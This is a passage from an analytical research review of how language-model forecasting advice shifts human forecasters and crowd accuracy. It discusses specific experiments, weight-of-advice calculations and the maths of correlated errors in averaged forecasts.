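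Users may also have recognized implausible advice and discounted it. The noisy assistant's forecast was about 24 times as far from the truth as the superforecasting assistant's on migrants, about six times as far on AI papers and nearly five times as far on the rouble. The noisy group's errors were only 2.0, 1.6 and 1.4 times as large as the superforecasting group's. At least one group must therefore have departed from its assistant's published forecasts. Users of the noisy assistant may have rejected bad numbers, users of the superforecasting assistant may have ignored good ones, or the numbers given in the conversations may have differed from the published ones. The researchers recorded no first forecasts that could show which explanation is right.

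Evidence from other tasks gives little reason to assume that people reliably reject advice far from their own view. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people judged a series of images with recommendations from an AI system. They changed their judgements most when the recommendation contradicted an extreme initial view. However, they were choosing between two possibilities, and a forecast of migrant numbers that is several times too high may be easier to recognize as absurd.

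### Did inflated numbers happen to help?

On the hash-rate question, many participants seem to have entered a bitcoin price, which misses by almost 100% of the true value. People didn't need an inflated number to avoid this mistake. Copying the superforecasting assistant's forecast would have reduced the error to 49%, and copying the noisy assistant's would have reduced it to 57%.

The superforecasting assistant's advice was good enough to correct the confusion, but its users' median answer was so low that at least half of them must have answered far below their own assistant's forecast. Perhaps they asked the assistant only what bitcoin would do by the end of the year and got an answer about its price. The bitcoin question can't explain the noisy group's advantage over the control group, because the advantage remains when that question is excluded.

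Inflated numbers can help for a more general reason. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Crowd control*, took advantage of the fact that people tend to underestimate large quantities. They asked 216 students 36 questions about quantities, showed them estimates from other members of their group, and let them answer again. In earlier data, they had found that the logarithm of the median estimate was about 0.9 times the logarithm of the truth:

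$$\log(\text{median estimate}) \approx 0.9\,\log(\text{truth})$$

If the true number is one million, its base-10 logarithm is 6, so the median estimate has a logarithm of about 5.4, which is roughly 250,000, or a quarter of the right answer. Jayles and colleagues therefore divided the logarithm of a group's median by 0.9 to get a better guess at the truth, and showed people the estimates closest to that higher figure. This improved the groups' accuracy more than showing randomly chosen estimates or those closest to the ordinary median. The students also gave more weight to estimates above their own than to those below.

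An assistant that always errs upward could help forecasters in the same way. They might also follow it more readily than one that errs downward, and the superforecasting assistant erred downward on five of the six questions. However, Jayles and colleagues chose their correction to match the size of the bias, whereas the noisy assistant's exaggeration ranged from 13% to 471%. We also can't tell from absolute errors whether Schoenegger and colleagues' participants were guessing too low. On the question about migrants, where the exaggeration was greatest, the noisy assistant's users did hardly any better than the control group.

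Discussion alone therefore cannot explain the differences between the assistants, people in both groups cannot all have copied the published forecasts, and the hash-rate question cannot explain the noisy group's advantage over the control group. The results do not show how much of that advantage came from a rough sense of scale, how much came from discussion, or how much bad advice people rejected. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* also notes that the trial does not isolate the mechanism. Testing an assistant whose numbers were wrong by a factor of a hundred would help, because people who rely on it for a sense of scale should do badly, while those who benefit from talking the question through should still improve.

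### A case in which bad advice did harm

Bad advice from a language model can make people less accurate. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues had people answer ten two-option questions for money. Some were trivia, and others were forecasts, such as whether the S&P 500 share index would close higher on a given day. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. The answers to the forecasting questions were not yet known, so the researchers gave the model the recent trend and told it to treat the outcome it rated most likely as the right one.

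People who took the quiz alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. Those who talked to Claude got 82.4% right when it argued for the correct answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. These figures combine all question types, so they do not show how much the bad advice lowered accuracy on the forecasting questions. People followed the misleading advice 46% of the time, even though the researchers had warned them that their partner's input might not be helpful.

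The different format probably explains much of the contrast with the noisy assistant. A question with two options has no roughly right answer, so a person who switches from the right option to the wrong one gets no partial credit. When the answer is a quantity, bad advice still helps anyone whose own guess would have been worse. Claude's advice also targeted the wrong answer. The noisy assistant's advice could not, because the assistant did not have the right answer and just forecast by a bad method. The comparison group matters too, because only Liu and colleagues included people working alone.

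Liu and colleagues also found that people became more wary. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, the share of people who followed it fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each further question. After people had held firmly to a correct answer against Claude's arguments, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time overall, down from 72.6%. This suggests that people give an adviser less weight once they have caught it in an error, which is easier with trivia than with a forecast whose outcome is five weeks away.

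### Changing only the assistant's confidence

The noisy assistant gave worse forecasts and also expressed them with more confidence, so the trial can't separate the two effects. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) has a similar problem. It compares a simulated assistant whose stated confidence matches its accuracy with an overconfident one that has the same distribution of stated confidence but lower accuracy. When the overconfident assistant states 80% confidence, for example, it is right only 70% of the time on average. Its users therefore receive more wrong answers as well as misleading confidence levels.

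Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the AI's stated confidence instead of its accuracy. Their 126 participants guessed which of three cities a photograph showed, saw an AI suggestion with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

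| Average stated confidence | Suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

People still gained from both miscalibrated assistants, but much less than from the accurate one. With the overconfident assistant they accepted more wrong suggestions, and with the underconfident one they rejected more correct ones. Only about a quarter of each group noticed that the stated confidence was wrong. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people about the miscalibration and gave them feedback on their answers. About three quarters recognized it, but they also lost trust in the AI's answers and rejected more good advice, so their results did not improve.

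Hedged wording can also help people tell good answers from bad ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged whether a partner in a puzzle task had understood an instruction. They rated correct and incorrect responses almost equally likely to be right when the replies were generic, but rated the correct ones 27.7 points higher on a 100-point scale when the replies were hedged. Hedging helps in this way only if the assistant hedges more on doubtful answers, since hedging everything equally would just make people trust it less.

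### What an underconfident forecaster would show

A search of preprints found no forecasting experiment that used a deliberately underconfident language-model assistant or randomly varied a model's stated confidence. Such a study may exist, but the closest match found was the photograph experiment. It is an imperfect guide to forecasting because its AI gave an answer and a confidence score separately, whereas a forecast of whether an event will happen is itself a statement of confidence. An assistant that says 60% when it should say 80% gives a worse forecast and may also lead people to think the forecast is uninformative.

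An experiment could compare an overconfident assistant with an underconfident one that is equally inaccurate. Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 80% of the time. An assistant that always says 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, while one that always says 60% and one that always says 100% both have an expected score of 0.20. If people benefit mainly from talking through the question, both faulty assistants should help them about equally. If they benefit from receiving a firm number, the overconfident assistant should help more. If they protect themselves by rejecting implausible advice, they may reject a forecast of 100% but accept one of 60%, which looks like ordinary caution. The experiment with the noisy assistant could not test this last possibility, because that assistant's advice was always extreme.

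When a forecast is a quantity, researchers can vary how confident the model sounds without changing the number. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) varies tone in this way for model explanations in a task other than forecasting. It randomly assigns each explanation a hedged, neutral or confident tone by changing words such as "might" and "definitely", whether or not the explanation contains an error. In a forecasting version, participants would read either an accurate or an inflated estimate, in either hedged or confident language. If the inflated estimate harmed participants' forecasts more in confident language, the tone would be responsible, since the number would be the same.

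## How far do forecasters move toward the model's number?

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, the most direct measurement so far, people moved about two fifths of the way from their first forecast to a number labelled as AI advice. A different calculation on the same revisions gives more than half. The researchers fixed the numbers in advance, so no participant talked to a language model. The experiments with real models in the previous two sections mostly measured accuracy.

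### Why agreement is weak evidence of influence

Forecasters and language models draw on much of the same information, so their forecasts can be close even when the forecaster hasn't seen the model's. For example, if a central bank hints at a rate cut, a forecaster who has read its statement may put the chance of a cut at 70%, and a model with access to the statement may produce a forecast of 72%.

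Recording a first forecast removes most of this problem, because that forecast already reflects whatever the person had read. But people also change their answers when they look at a question again. Suppose somebody forecasts 300 applications for a grant, sees advice of 500, then rereads the question, realizes she misread last year's figure, and changes her answer to 450. Her weight of advice, the share of the distance from her first forecast to the advice that she covered, is 150/200, or 0.75, even if she ignored the advice. When the advice is good, rethinking the question and following the advice move the forecast in the same direction, so weight of advice measures their combined effect rather than the effect of the advice alone.

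Varying the advice at random deals with this too. An experimenter could show half the participants a forecast of 40% for an event and the other half a forecast of 70%. Both halves have read the same news and both get a second look, so apart from chance, only the number they saw can separate their final forecasts. The average weight on the advice is then

$$w=\frac{\text{mean final forecast}_{\,70\%\text{ group}}-\text{mean final forecast}_{\,40\%\text{ group}}}{70\%-40\%}$$

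If the groups' final forecasts average 58% and 46%, they differ by 12 points. The model numbers they were shown differ by 30 points, so the weight is 12/30, or 0.4. This assumes that people give both numbers the same weight. If they find 70% implausible and discount it, the result is harder to interpret. The calculation doesn't require first forecasts, but they would help show how much individuals differed.

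Schoenegger and colleagues came close to this design when they randomly assigned people to different assistants. Users of the noisy assistant gave much larger answers to the Bitcoin question, which shows that the assistant influenced them. But we can't calculate how much weight people gave the model's number, because people with the same assistant may have seen different numbers.

Another option is to hide the model's forecast from a control group, as Abeliuk and colleagues did on the SAGE platform. In one question, participants forecast the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar on 29 June 2018. The two groups' forecasts looked similar at first, but as new exchange rates came in, the control group shifted toward the correct answer, while the people who could see the machine's forecast stayed closer to it. Both groups had the same charts of past rates, so the machine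 forecast is the most likely reason for the difference, and on this question it seems to have kept people from moving as far toward the correct answer.

### The city manager experiment

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Yueyang Liu and Wichinpong Park Sinchaisri asked 69 people to play city managers in an online game, as part of a university course assignment. In each round, a task card described a municipal problem, such as predicting the number of applications to a grant programme, and gave some information about it. Players entered a first forecast, saw a recommended number and then entered a final forecast. The final forecast determined 75% of the round's score and the first forecast 25%.

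The number came with one of three labels: "enterprise AI", which the game described as the city's own decision-support system; "personal AI", an outside assistant; or a human expert. The researchers controlled the advice by fixing the numbers in advance, so players could not question the adviser as they could a chatbot.

Each label appeared alone in two rounds, which makes 138 rounds per label. The researchers calculated the weight on the advice in two ways.

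| Label on the advice | Pooled weight | 95% interval for pooled weight | Average of players' own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.71 | 0.44 |

There is no good evidence that players trusted one source more than another. The pooled intervals overlap heavily, the averages rank the sources in a different order, and none of the differences between the averages is statistically significant. The labels also appeared on different tasks in a fixed order, so even a clear difference might have come from the tasks.

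### Why the two calculations disagree

For the last column, Liu and Sinchaisri averaged each player's weight of advice across rounds, then averaged across players. They left out rounds in which the advice was less than five units from the first forecast, and counted weights below 0 as 0 and those above 1 as 1. Other reasonable choices changed the results by no more than 0.03.

For the pooled figure, they looked for the single weight that best fits all 138 revisions at once, in the sense of leaving the smallest squared errors. If $g_i$ is the distance between the first forecast and the advice in round $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of advice in that round, the best-fitting weight is

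$$w_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{\sum_i g_i^2\,w_i}{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

The pooled weight is also an average, but each round counts in proportion to the square of the distance between the player's starting estimate and the advice. A round in which the advice was 100 units away counts a hundred times as much as one in which it was 10 units away. If one player starts 100 units from the advice and moves 80 units toward it, and another starts 10 units away and doesn't move, their weights are 0.8 and 0. The ordinary average is 0.4, but the pooled weight is 0.79 because the second player's round hardly counts.

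The pooled weight is higher than the average for all three labels, so players must have tended to cover a larger share of the distance when the advice was far from their first forecast. The average describes how a typical player treated a typical piece of advice, while the pooled weight is more informative about what happened to outlying forecasts, which contribute most to the spread of a group.

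However, the pooled weight is also more affected by corrections that players would have made without advice. A player who misreads the task card is likely to start far from the advice, and may correct the mistake on a second look. Players' mean absolute error over these rounds and the two that showed both AI sources fell from 69.4 to 45.6, but the experiment had no rounds without advice, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. Because most of the score depended on the final forecast, some players may also have rushed the first one. Both effects would make the advice look more influential than it was.

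### Two AI sources at once

In two more rounds, players saw recommendations from both the enterprise AI and the personal AI. The weights that best fit their final forecasts were

$$\text{final}=0.35\times\text{first forecast}+0.37\times\text{enterprise AI}+0.28\times\text{personal AI}$$

A player who started at 400 and saw 500 from the enterprise AI and 700 from the personal AI would end at 521 by this rule. The uncertainty is again considerable, since Liu and Sinchaisri's interval for the personal AI's relative influence translates into a weight between about 0.18 and 0.38.

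Players gave the two AI sources a combined weight of 0.65, the same as the enterprise AI received alone and somewhat more than the 0.55 for the personal AI alone. Adding a second source therefore seems mainly to have reduced the weight on the first, and players still gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecast. This reading is tentative because the tasks were different and the intervals are wide.

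In later rounds, the researchers tested whether players simply averaged what they saw. In some of them, they set the enterprise AI's number as far from the truth as the personal AI's, but on the other side. If the outcome was 500 and the personal AI's number was 560, the enterprise AI's number was 440, so averaging the two would have given exactly 500. Players still missed by 24.9 on average, because they held on to part of their first forecasts or trusted one source more than the other.

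The weights fitted to the earlier rounds predicted this average miss fairly well, at 22.2, but they predicted individual forecasts badly. Their predictions differed from the players' actual forecasts by 30.2 on average, which is more than the players' own average miss.

### Who looks at the advice?

How far a group moves also depends on how many of its members consult the model. In ten rounds of the city manager game, players had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's number. They revealed it in 50.7% of rounds when the code had four characters. With a ten-character code and an eight-second limit, they revealed it in 19.6%, partly because more than half of their attempts failed.

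In the two rounds with four-character codes, most players either revealed the advice both times (29 players) or not at all (28), and only 12 revealed it once. If every player had been equally likely to reveal it in each round, about 34 would have done so exactly once. Over all ten rounds, 20 of the 69 players never saw the personal AI's number.

Suppose half of a group consults a model and moves 40% of the way to its forecast. The group's average movement is then 20%, although half of its forecasts are as independent as before. An organiser who knows which forecasters consulted the model can separate the two halves, and one who knows only the average cannot. (Typing a code against the clock is an odd stand-in for opening a chatbot, so the percentages themselves probably don't carry over.)

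### Do people move further when the advice is better?

Following a model would matter less if forecasters did so mainly when it was right. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (2023) reports on 118 students who answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 academic subjects, received advice from a GPT model and could then change their answers. They gave correct advice no significantly greater weight than incorrect advice, but they relied on advice more when they were unfamiliar with the topic. Forecasters have even less chance to check whether advice is right, because their questions, unlike these, don't have known answers yet.

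On SAGE, forecasters showed some ability to tell when the machine was useful. Abeliuk and colleagues measured skill on a separate set of questions and found that the more skilled half gave the machine forecasts a weight of about 0.15, compared with 0.07 for the less skilled half. The more skilled half also responded about three times as strongly to whether the machine was outperforming people on a given question.

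Small movements toward the model's number can still improve accuracy. Benjamin and colleagues compared SAGE users who could see the machine's forecast first with users who could not. On questions for which the study's strongest statistical model was available, the combined forecasts of those who could see it had Brier scores 6% better.

People on SAGE gave more weight to a machine forecast that confirmed what they already believed. But the people judging images in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* changed their minds least when the recommendation confirmed an extreme first view or when their first view was in the middle. The two results may not conflict, because the image study measured the size of the change, while the weight on SAGE is a share of the distance between a person's first view and the machine forecast. Someone who is 95% sure and fully accepts a recommendation of 98% moves only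 three points, which is a small change but all of the available distance.

Forecasters on SAGE and in the city manager game also gave the machine forecast more weight when it was further from the control group's forecast. The weight rose by about 0.06 with each standard deviation of distance. (Abeliuk and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in their introduction, but this is the direction of the coefficients in their regression.) This suggests that a forecaster with an unusual view may be especially likely to give it up after seeing a model's number. Whether that is good depends on why her view was unusual, since she may have misread the question or may have information the model lacks.

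### First answers before live model advice

Few experiments record people's forecasts before and after they consult a real language model. The Auckland study by Lippert and colleagues did, so researchers could use its data to test convergence as well as accuracy. They could measure how much closer the students moved to GPT-4's own forecasts, then subtract any similar movement in the web-search group to account for revisions students made just because they reconsidered. The test would be imperfect because many students may never have asked GPT-4 for a complete set of forecasts.

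*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) studied pension decisions instead of forecasts. In the study, 400 South Korean employees chose a pension portfolio, received either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation from an AI system, and could then choose again. Of these, 81% revised their portfolios, and 95% of those who revised moved toward the recommendation, or about 77% of all participants. Most combined the recommendation with their first choice instead of adopting it outright.

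Some participants wrongly believed that their first portfolio was better than the recommended one. They revised their portfolios as much as everyone else, but less of their revision was toward the recommendation. Counting how many people revised their portfolios would not have shown this difference.

The recommendations came from two leading AI models, which gave substantially different advice from identical information. Participants moved toward whichever recommendation they received. If forecasters do the same, people who consult different models may move toward different numbers, and their forecasts will converge less than if they had all used one model. But a portfolio also reflects how much risk a person wants to take, so savers may have more reason than forecasters to keep their own view.

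### Ming's pilot

Ming's pilot comes closer to everyday forecasting, because its participants used real language models to forecast real events. But it recorded no forecasts from before participants consulted the model, so it provides only indirect evidence of how far they moved toward the model's forecast.

The questions were 30 Polymarket contracts on economics, international relations and business, which resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. In the main study, 78 adults in Berkeley, California, 42 of them students, made forecasts in 26 teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and the other fourteen could each use one of four models: Llama 3.1 (8B), Qwen3 (8B), GPT-4o or Gemini 3 Pro. Each team discussed ten questions, assigned at random, and each member entered their own forecast.

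Ming afterwards sorted the 42 people who had a model into three groups by how they had used it. "Automators" mostly adopted its answer, "Validators" used it to check a guess they had already made, and "Cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with it. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100.

| Forecaster | People | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 35 | 14.7 | 14.4 to 15.0 |
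| Automators | 24 | 10.4 | 9.7 to 11.0 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 | 20.6 to 42.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 | 3.5 to 4.1 |
| Average of the four models alone | | 5.5 | |
| Polymarket price | | 3.5 | |

These figures may not mean that most people with a model copy it, because the Automators' score was nearly twice the models' average and worse than the 7.1 that the weakest model, Llama, scored alone. Ming's opening summary, however, describes people who deferred to the model as matching it.

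The scores allow a rough check on how much the Automators can have copied. Suppose that they would have scored 14.7 without help and that the models offered them forecasts worth 5.5. If they had copied the model on some questions and ignored it on the rest, copying on about 47% of questions would be enough to produce 10.4:

$$\frac{14.7-10.4}{14.7-5.5}\approx 0.47$$

If participants had instead moved by the same share on every question, they would have covered at most about 41% of the distance. Either way, the result looks more like the partial movement in the city manager game than wholesale copying. The other possibility is that participants copied the models but got worse forecasts from them than Ming did, which may have happened because they asked vaguer questions or asked at a different time. A record of the forecasts participants saw would show which explanation is right.

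The Validators' score is even harder to explain as movement toward the model. Someone who moves the same share of the way toward a more accurate forecaster on every question cannot end up with a worse score. If the Validators had moved this way toward forecasts that scored 5.5, they would have had to start at 31.7 or worse, more than twice the error of the people without a model. More plausibly, some of them kept a bad guess or became surer of it. Ming's notes support this explanation, because they describe Validators using the model to firm up their own reasoning rather than challenge it.

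### How far can the pilot be trusted?

Ming calls the findings preliminary and treats the comparisons between the three groups as descriptive. Participants chose how to use the model, so the Cyborgs may have been better forecasters to begin with. They scored far higher than other users on questionnaires about curiosity, intellectual humility and perspective-taking. Two of the three groups had only nine members each. Ming also does not describe hiding the forecasting scores from whoever sorted participants into groups. Knowing that a person had forecast well could make their conversation with the model look more thoughtful.

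The analysis treats people as independent, although they worked in teams of three. Teammates answered the same ten questions after discussing them, so the 35 people without a model are closer to 12 separate observations. The intervals are therefore too narrow.

The scores also need checking. Ming excluded one participant whose Brier score was −0.005, which is impossible for an average of squares and points to an error in the data or the scoring. The interval for the people without a model also implies that their scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.9 points, which is surprisingly low for ten questions each. Someone who gives 80% to each of ten events scores 10 if one doesn't happen and 16 if two don't, so a single event can change the score by 6 points. Ming acknowledges the low variation within groups but does not explain it.

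Participants may also have moved toward the market price rather than the model's number. The questions came from a live market, and entering its price as a forecast would have scored about 3.5, compared with 3.8 for the Cyborgs. Ming describes no rule against looking at the market, and says the next study should fix the time of each forecast relative to the market.

### A model that withheld its answers

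Ming also tested a separate group of 30 people, in ten teams, with a model adjusted to ask questions and prompt reasoning but give no direct answers, so they had no model forecast to copy. Those whom Ming classified as would-be Automators scored 14.9, about the same as people without a model, while the Automators who could get answers scored 10.4. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the Automators' advantage came entirely from the model's answers rather than from discussing the question.

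That is a lot to assume, because the 30 people formed a separate pool and their model came from the weakest tier in the study, so the missing answers were not the only difference. It is also unclear how to identify the people who would have adopted the model's answer if there had been one.

Nine of the 30, or 30%, worked like Cyborgs, compared with 21% in the main study. Ming reads this as a shift in the expected direction, but with groups this small the difference could easily be chance. Participants disliked the model, rating their satisfaction at about 1 or 2 out of 10.

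The Cyborgs in this group scored 4.2, almost as well as those in the main study. Their model gave them no forecast, so their accuracy can't have come from moving toward one. They may have been good forecasters already, benefited from the model's questions, or looked at the market price. The same explanations could apply to the Cyborgs in the main study, so a score close to the model's doesn't by itself show that a person followed it.

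Ming is preparing a larger, preregistered replication that will define the three styles in advance and, where possible, assign people to them. The replication could measure how far people using each style move toward the model's forecasts if participants also entered their own forecast before opening the model and the researchers saved every number it gave them.

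## What happens to a crowd's forecast when its members consult the same model?

If forecasters move toward a model that is more accurate than they are, most of them will improve, but their average can still get worse. This is because mistakes they all take from the model don't cancel in the average the way their individual mistakes partly do. Whether the average improves depends largely on how much error the forecasters shared before they consulted the model.

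### Why averaging works, and when it stops working

Suppose that $n$ people forecast the same quantity. Call the difference between person $i$'s forecast and the truth $e_i$. Over many questions these errors average zero, and each person's errors have variance $s$, which is then the same thing as their mean squared error. The error of the crowd's mean forecast is the mean of the individual errors:

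$$\bar e=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i$$

To find its variance, square this expression and take the expected value. The squared sum contains $n$ terms of the form $e_i^2$, each with expected value $s$. It also contains $n(n-1)$ products of two different people's errors. If the errors of any two people have correlation $r$, each product has expected value $rs$. So

$$\text{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{ns+n(n-1)rs}{n^2}=\frac{s\,(1+(n-1)r)}{n}$$

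If the forecasters' errors are independent, $r$ is 0 and the error variance of the mean forecast is $s/n$. The mean of 100 forecasts then has a hundredth of one person's error variance, so its typical error is a tenth as large. If $r$ is 1, everyone makes the same error and the variance stays at $s$ however many people take part.

Dividing $s$ by this variance gives the number of independent forecasters who would do as well as the crowd:

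$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

At a correlation of 0.2, 100 people count as 100/20.8, or about 4.8, independent ones. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/r$, which is 5 here. Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces 100 people to about 17.

Splitting each forecaster's error into a shared part with variance $rs$ and a personal part with variance $(1-r)s$ gives the same result. Averaging reduces the variance of the personal part to $(1-r)s/n$ but leaves that of the shared part at $rs$. Shared information can therefore bias the mean of even a large, skilled crowd, as *Neutral Pivoting* notes.

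*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) shows that a crowd gains most over its members when their judgements are as negatively correlated as possible, rather than independent. The average of two forecasters whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 is as accurate as the average of four independent ones, because when one forecaster is too high the other tends to be too low. When people consult the same model, their judgements become more positively correlated.

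### A hundred people move halfway to the model

Suppose that 100 people have independent errors with variance 1. A model's errors have variance 0.25, so its typical miss is half as large as a person's, and they are independent of the people's errors. Everybody moves halfway to the model's forecast, a little further than the average of about 40% in the city manager game. Each person's new error is half the old one plus half the model's, so its variance is

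$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^2\times 1+\left(\tfrac12\right)^2\times 0.25=0.3125$$

The crowd's mean forecast had an error variance of 0.01. It now has

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^2\times 0.01+\left(\tfrac12\right)^2\times 0.25=0.065$$

Each person's error variance has fallen by more than two thirds, which reduces their typical miss from 1 to 0.56. The crowd's error variance is six and a half times what it was, and its typical miss has risen from 0.1 to 0.25. Everyone's forecast now includes half of the model's error, so any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.0625/0.3125, or 0.2. The average of the 100 forecasts is therefore as accurate as the average of 4.8 forecasts with independent errors of the same variance.

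An identity that holds for any set of forecasts $x_i$ and any outcome $y$ accounts for the difference:

$$(\bar x-y)^2=\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-y)^2-\frac1n\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2$$

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the spread of the forecasts around their mean. In the example, the crowd's expected squared error was 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 before the advice and 0.3125 − 0.2475 = 0.065 after it. It rose because the spread fell by 0.7425, while the average individual error fell by only 0.6875.

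The identity also shows that the mean forecast's squared error can never exceed the members' average squared error, so beating its average member is weak evidence that a crowd forecasts well. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people had biased views about sports bets and found that the crowd still did better than its members, although it was not especially accurate. A crowd that copied a model outright would have the same error as its average member. Testing whether advice has harmed a crowd therefore requires comparing it with the same crowd, or a similar one, without the advice.

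If 0.2 of each person's error variance of 1 is instead shared, perhaps because everyone has read the same misleading news report, the unassisted crowd's error variance is 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208. After everybody moves halfway to the model's forecast, it nearly halves, to 0.208/4 + 0.0625, or about 0.115, whereas the same advice made the first crowd less accurate. Each individual's error variance falls from 1 to 0.3125 in both crowds, so measuring only individual accuracy would not reveal this difference.

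The table shows error variances for other weights on the model's forecast.

| Weight on the model | One person | Crowd of 100, independent errors | Crowd of 100, 0.2 shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.010 | 0.208 |
| 0.2 | 0.650 | 0.016 | 0.143 |
| 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.065 | 0.115 |
| 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.168 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In general, if the unassisted crowd has error variance $C$, the model has error variance $M$, and everyone gives the model the weight $w$, the crowd's new variance is $(1-w)^2C+w^2M$. This is an improvement only if

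$$C>\frac{w}{2-w}\,M$$

With a weight of 0.5, the crowd's forecast improves if its own error variance was more than a third of the model's, which here means more than 0.083. A crowd of 100 reaches that threshold when about 7% of each person's error variance is shared. Forecasters who follow the same news could easily share more than that, so the second crowd is probably more realistic. If people's errors are fully independent, moving halfway to this model begins to hurt accuracy once the crowd has more than twelve people.

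This helps explain an older debate, described in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, over whether seeing other people's answers grounds a crowd's estimates and makes them more accurate, or leads to herding and makes them less accurate. Both can happen, depending on the errors people start with.

### Why forecasters give the model too much weight for the crowd's good

A forecaster who wants to be as accurate as possible will give the model more than half the weight. With the error variances above, the best weight for an individual to put on the model is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. The best weight for the crowd is $C/(C+M)$, which is about 0.04 for the crowd with independent errors and 0.45 for the one with shared errors. If everyone in the second crowd uses the individual weight of 0.8, the crowd's variance is 0.168, compared with 0.114 at the crowd's best weight.

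The working paper *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* identifies the same problem. Each expert does well to use the AI's forecast, but the AI's opinion can then be overrepresented in the experts' average. This can happen even if no one trusts the AI too much, because the average counts the same AI forecast again for each expert who used it.

Even modest trust in a shared model adds up across a crowd. In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026), people judged online information with help from an AI prediction and other people's earlier judgements. In the version of the experiment that recorded people's first judgement before showing them anything else, the average user gave the AI's prediction 0.49 times the weight of their own impression (95% interval 0.33 to 0.67). If 100 forecasters used those relative weights, the AI's prediction would count as much in the average of their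 answers as 49 people's private impressions.

Shared information had a similar effect on the earnings website Estimize, where herding mattered most when influential users forecast early, according to WashU. A model that people consult before they answer resembles an influential user who always forecasts first.

A model can also correlate people's errors without giving them a numerical forecast. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) argues formally that if all the AI agents in a group receive the same evidence, their errors are highly correlated and averaging their forecasts brings no benefit over using a single agent. The argument applies less strictly to people because they bring their own knowledge. But if 100 forecasters ask a model for the main considerations and every answer omits an upcoming election, many of them may overlook it.

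Random variation in the model's replies does little to reduce the error its users share. If one forecaster gets 55% from the model and another gets 65%, averaging cancels the variation around 60% but not any error in the 60% itself. Using several models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If half of the first crowd consulted a second, equally accurate model with independent errors, the crowd's variance would be 0.034 instead of 0.065. If the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.6, the variance would be 0.053.

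The example also assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the crowd's. If the model has learned from the same misleading reports that people read, moving toward its forecast corrects less of the crowd's error. If the model's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the second crowd's shared error, moving halfway lowers the crowd's variance from 0.208 to 0.170 instead of 0.115. Above a correlation of about 0.84, the advice would make even this crowd's forecast less accurate.

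### The aggregate test with 991 forecasters

Schoenegger and colleagues predicted that their assistants would worsen the crowd's forecasts, because people with the same assistant might anchor on similar numbers. For each group, they took the median on each of the six questions and averaged the six medians. The figures use the same scale as their error scores, so lower is better, and the brackets contain 95% intervals.

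| | Control group | Superforecasting assistant | Noisy assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six questions | 0.55 (0.52 to 0.58) | 0.52 (0.51 to 0.53) | 0.41 (0.40 to 0.46) |
| Without Bitcoin | 0.15 (0.12 to 0.18) | 0.11 (0.10 to 0.12) | 0.28 (0.27 to 0.31) |

Across all six questions, the group with the deliberately bad ("noisy") assistant did best, and the other two groups hardly differed. Without the Bitcoin question, that group did worst by a wide margin. Only the six-question comparison was preregistered.

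Comparing the two rows shows how much the result depends on the Bitcoin question. Six times 0.55 is 3.30, and five times 0.15 is 0.75, so the control group's median on that question must have been about 2.6. The same calculation gives about 2.6 for the superforecasting group and 1.1 for the noisy group. The near-identical medians in the control and superforecasting groups are consistent with the many answers in those groups that could have been bitcoin prices. The Bitcoin question contributes more than three quarters of the total in both groups, so the preregistered test provides little evidence about how the superforecasting assistant affected the crowd on the other five questions.

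### Errors of the median forecast, or medians of individual errors?

These figures are most likely medians of individual errors, although Schoenegger and colleagues' wording leaves some doubt. They introduce the test as one of median forecasts, which would mean taking the middle forecast in each group and measuring how far it was from the truth. But they then describe calculating the median of the "dependent variable", which in their other analyses is each participant's error score, and they describe no step for putting the error of a median forecast on the same scale.

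The two measures can rank groups differently. Suppose the truth is 100 and five people forecast 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140. Their median forecast is right, but their individual errors are 40, 20, 0, 20 and 40, with a median of 20. Five others, who have all consulted one model, forecast 108, 109, 110, 111 and 112. Their median forecast is wrong by 10, and their median individual error is also 10. The second group has the smaller median individual error but the worse crowd forecast, so the median of individual errors would miss the kind of harm that the researchers wanted to test for.

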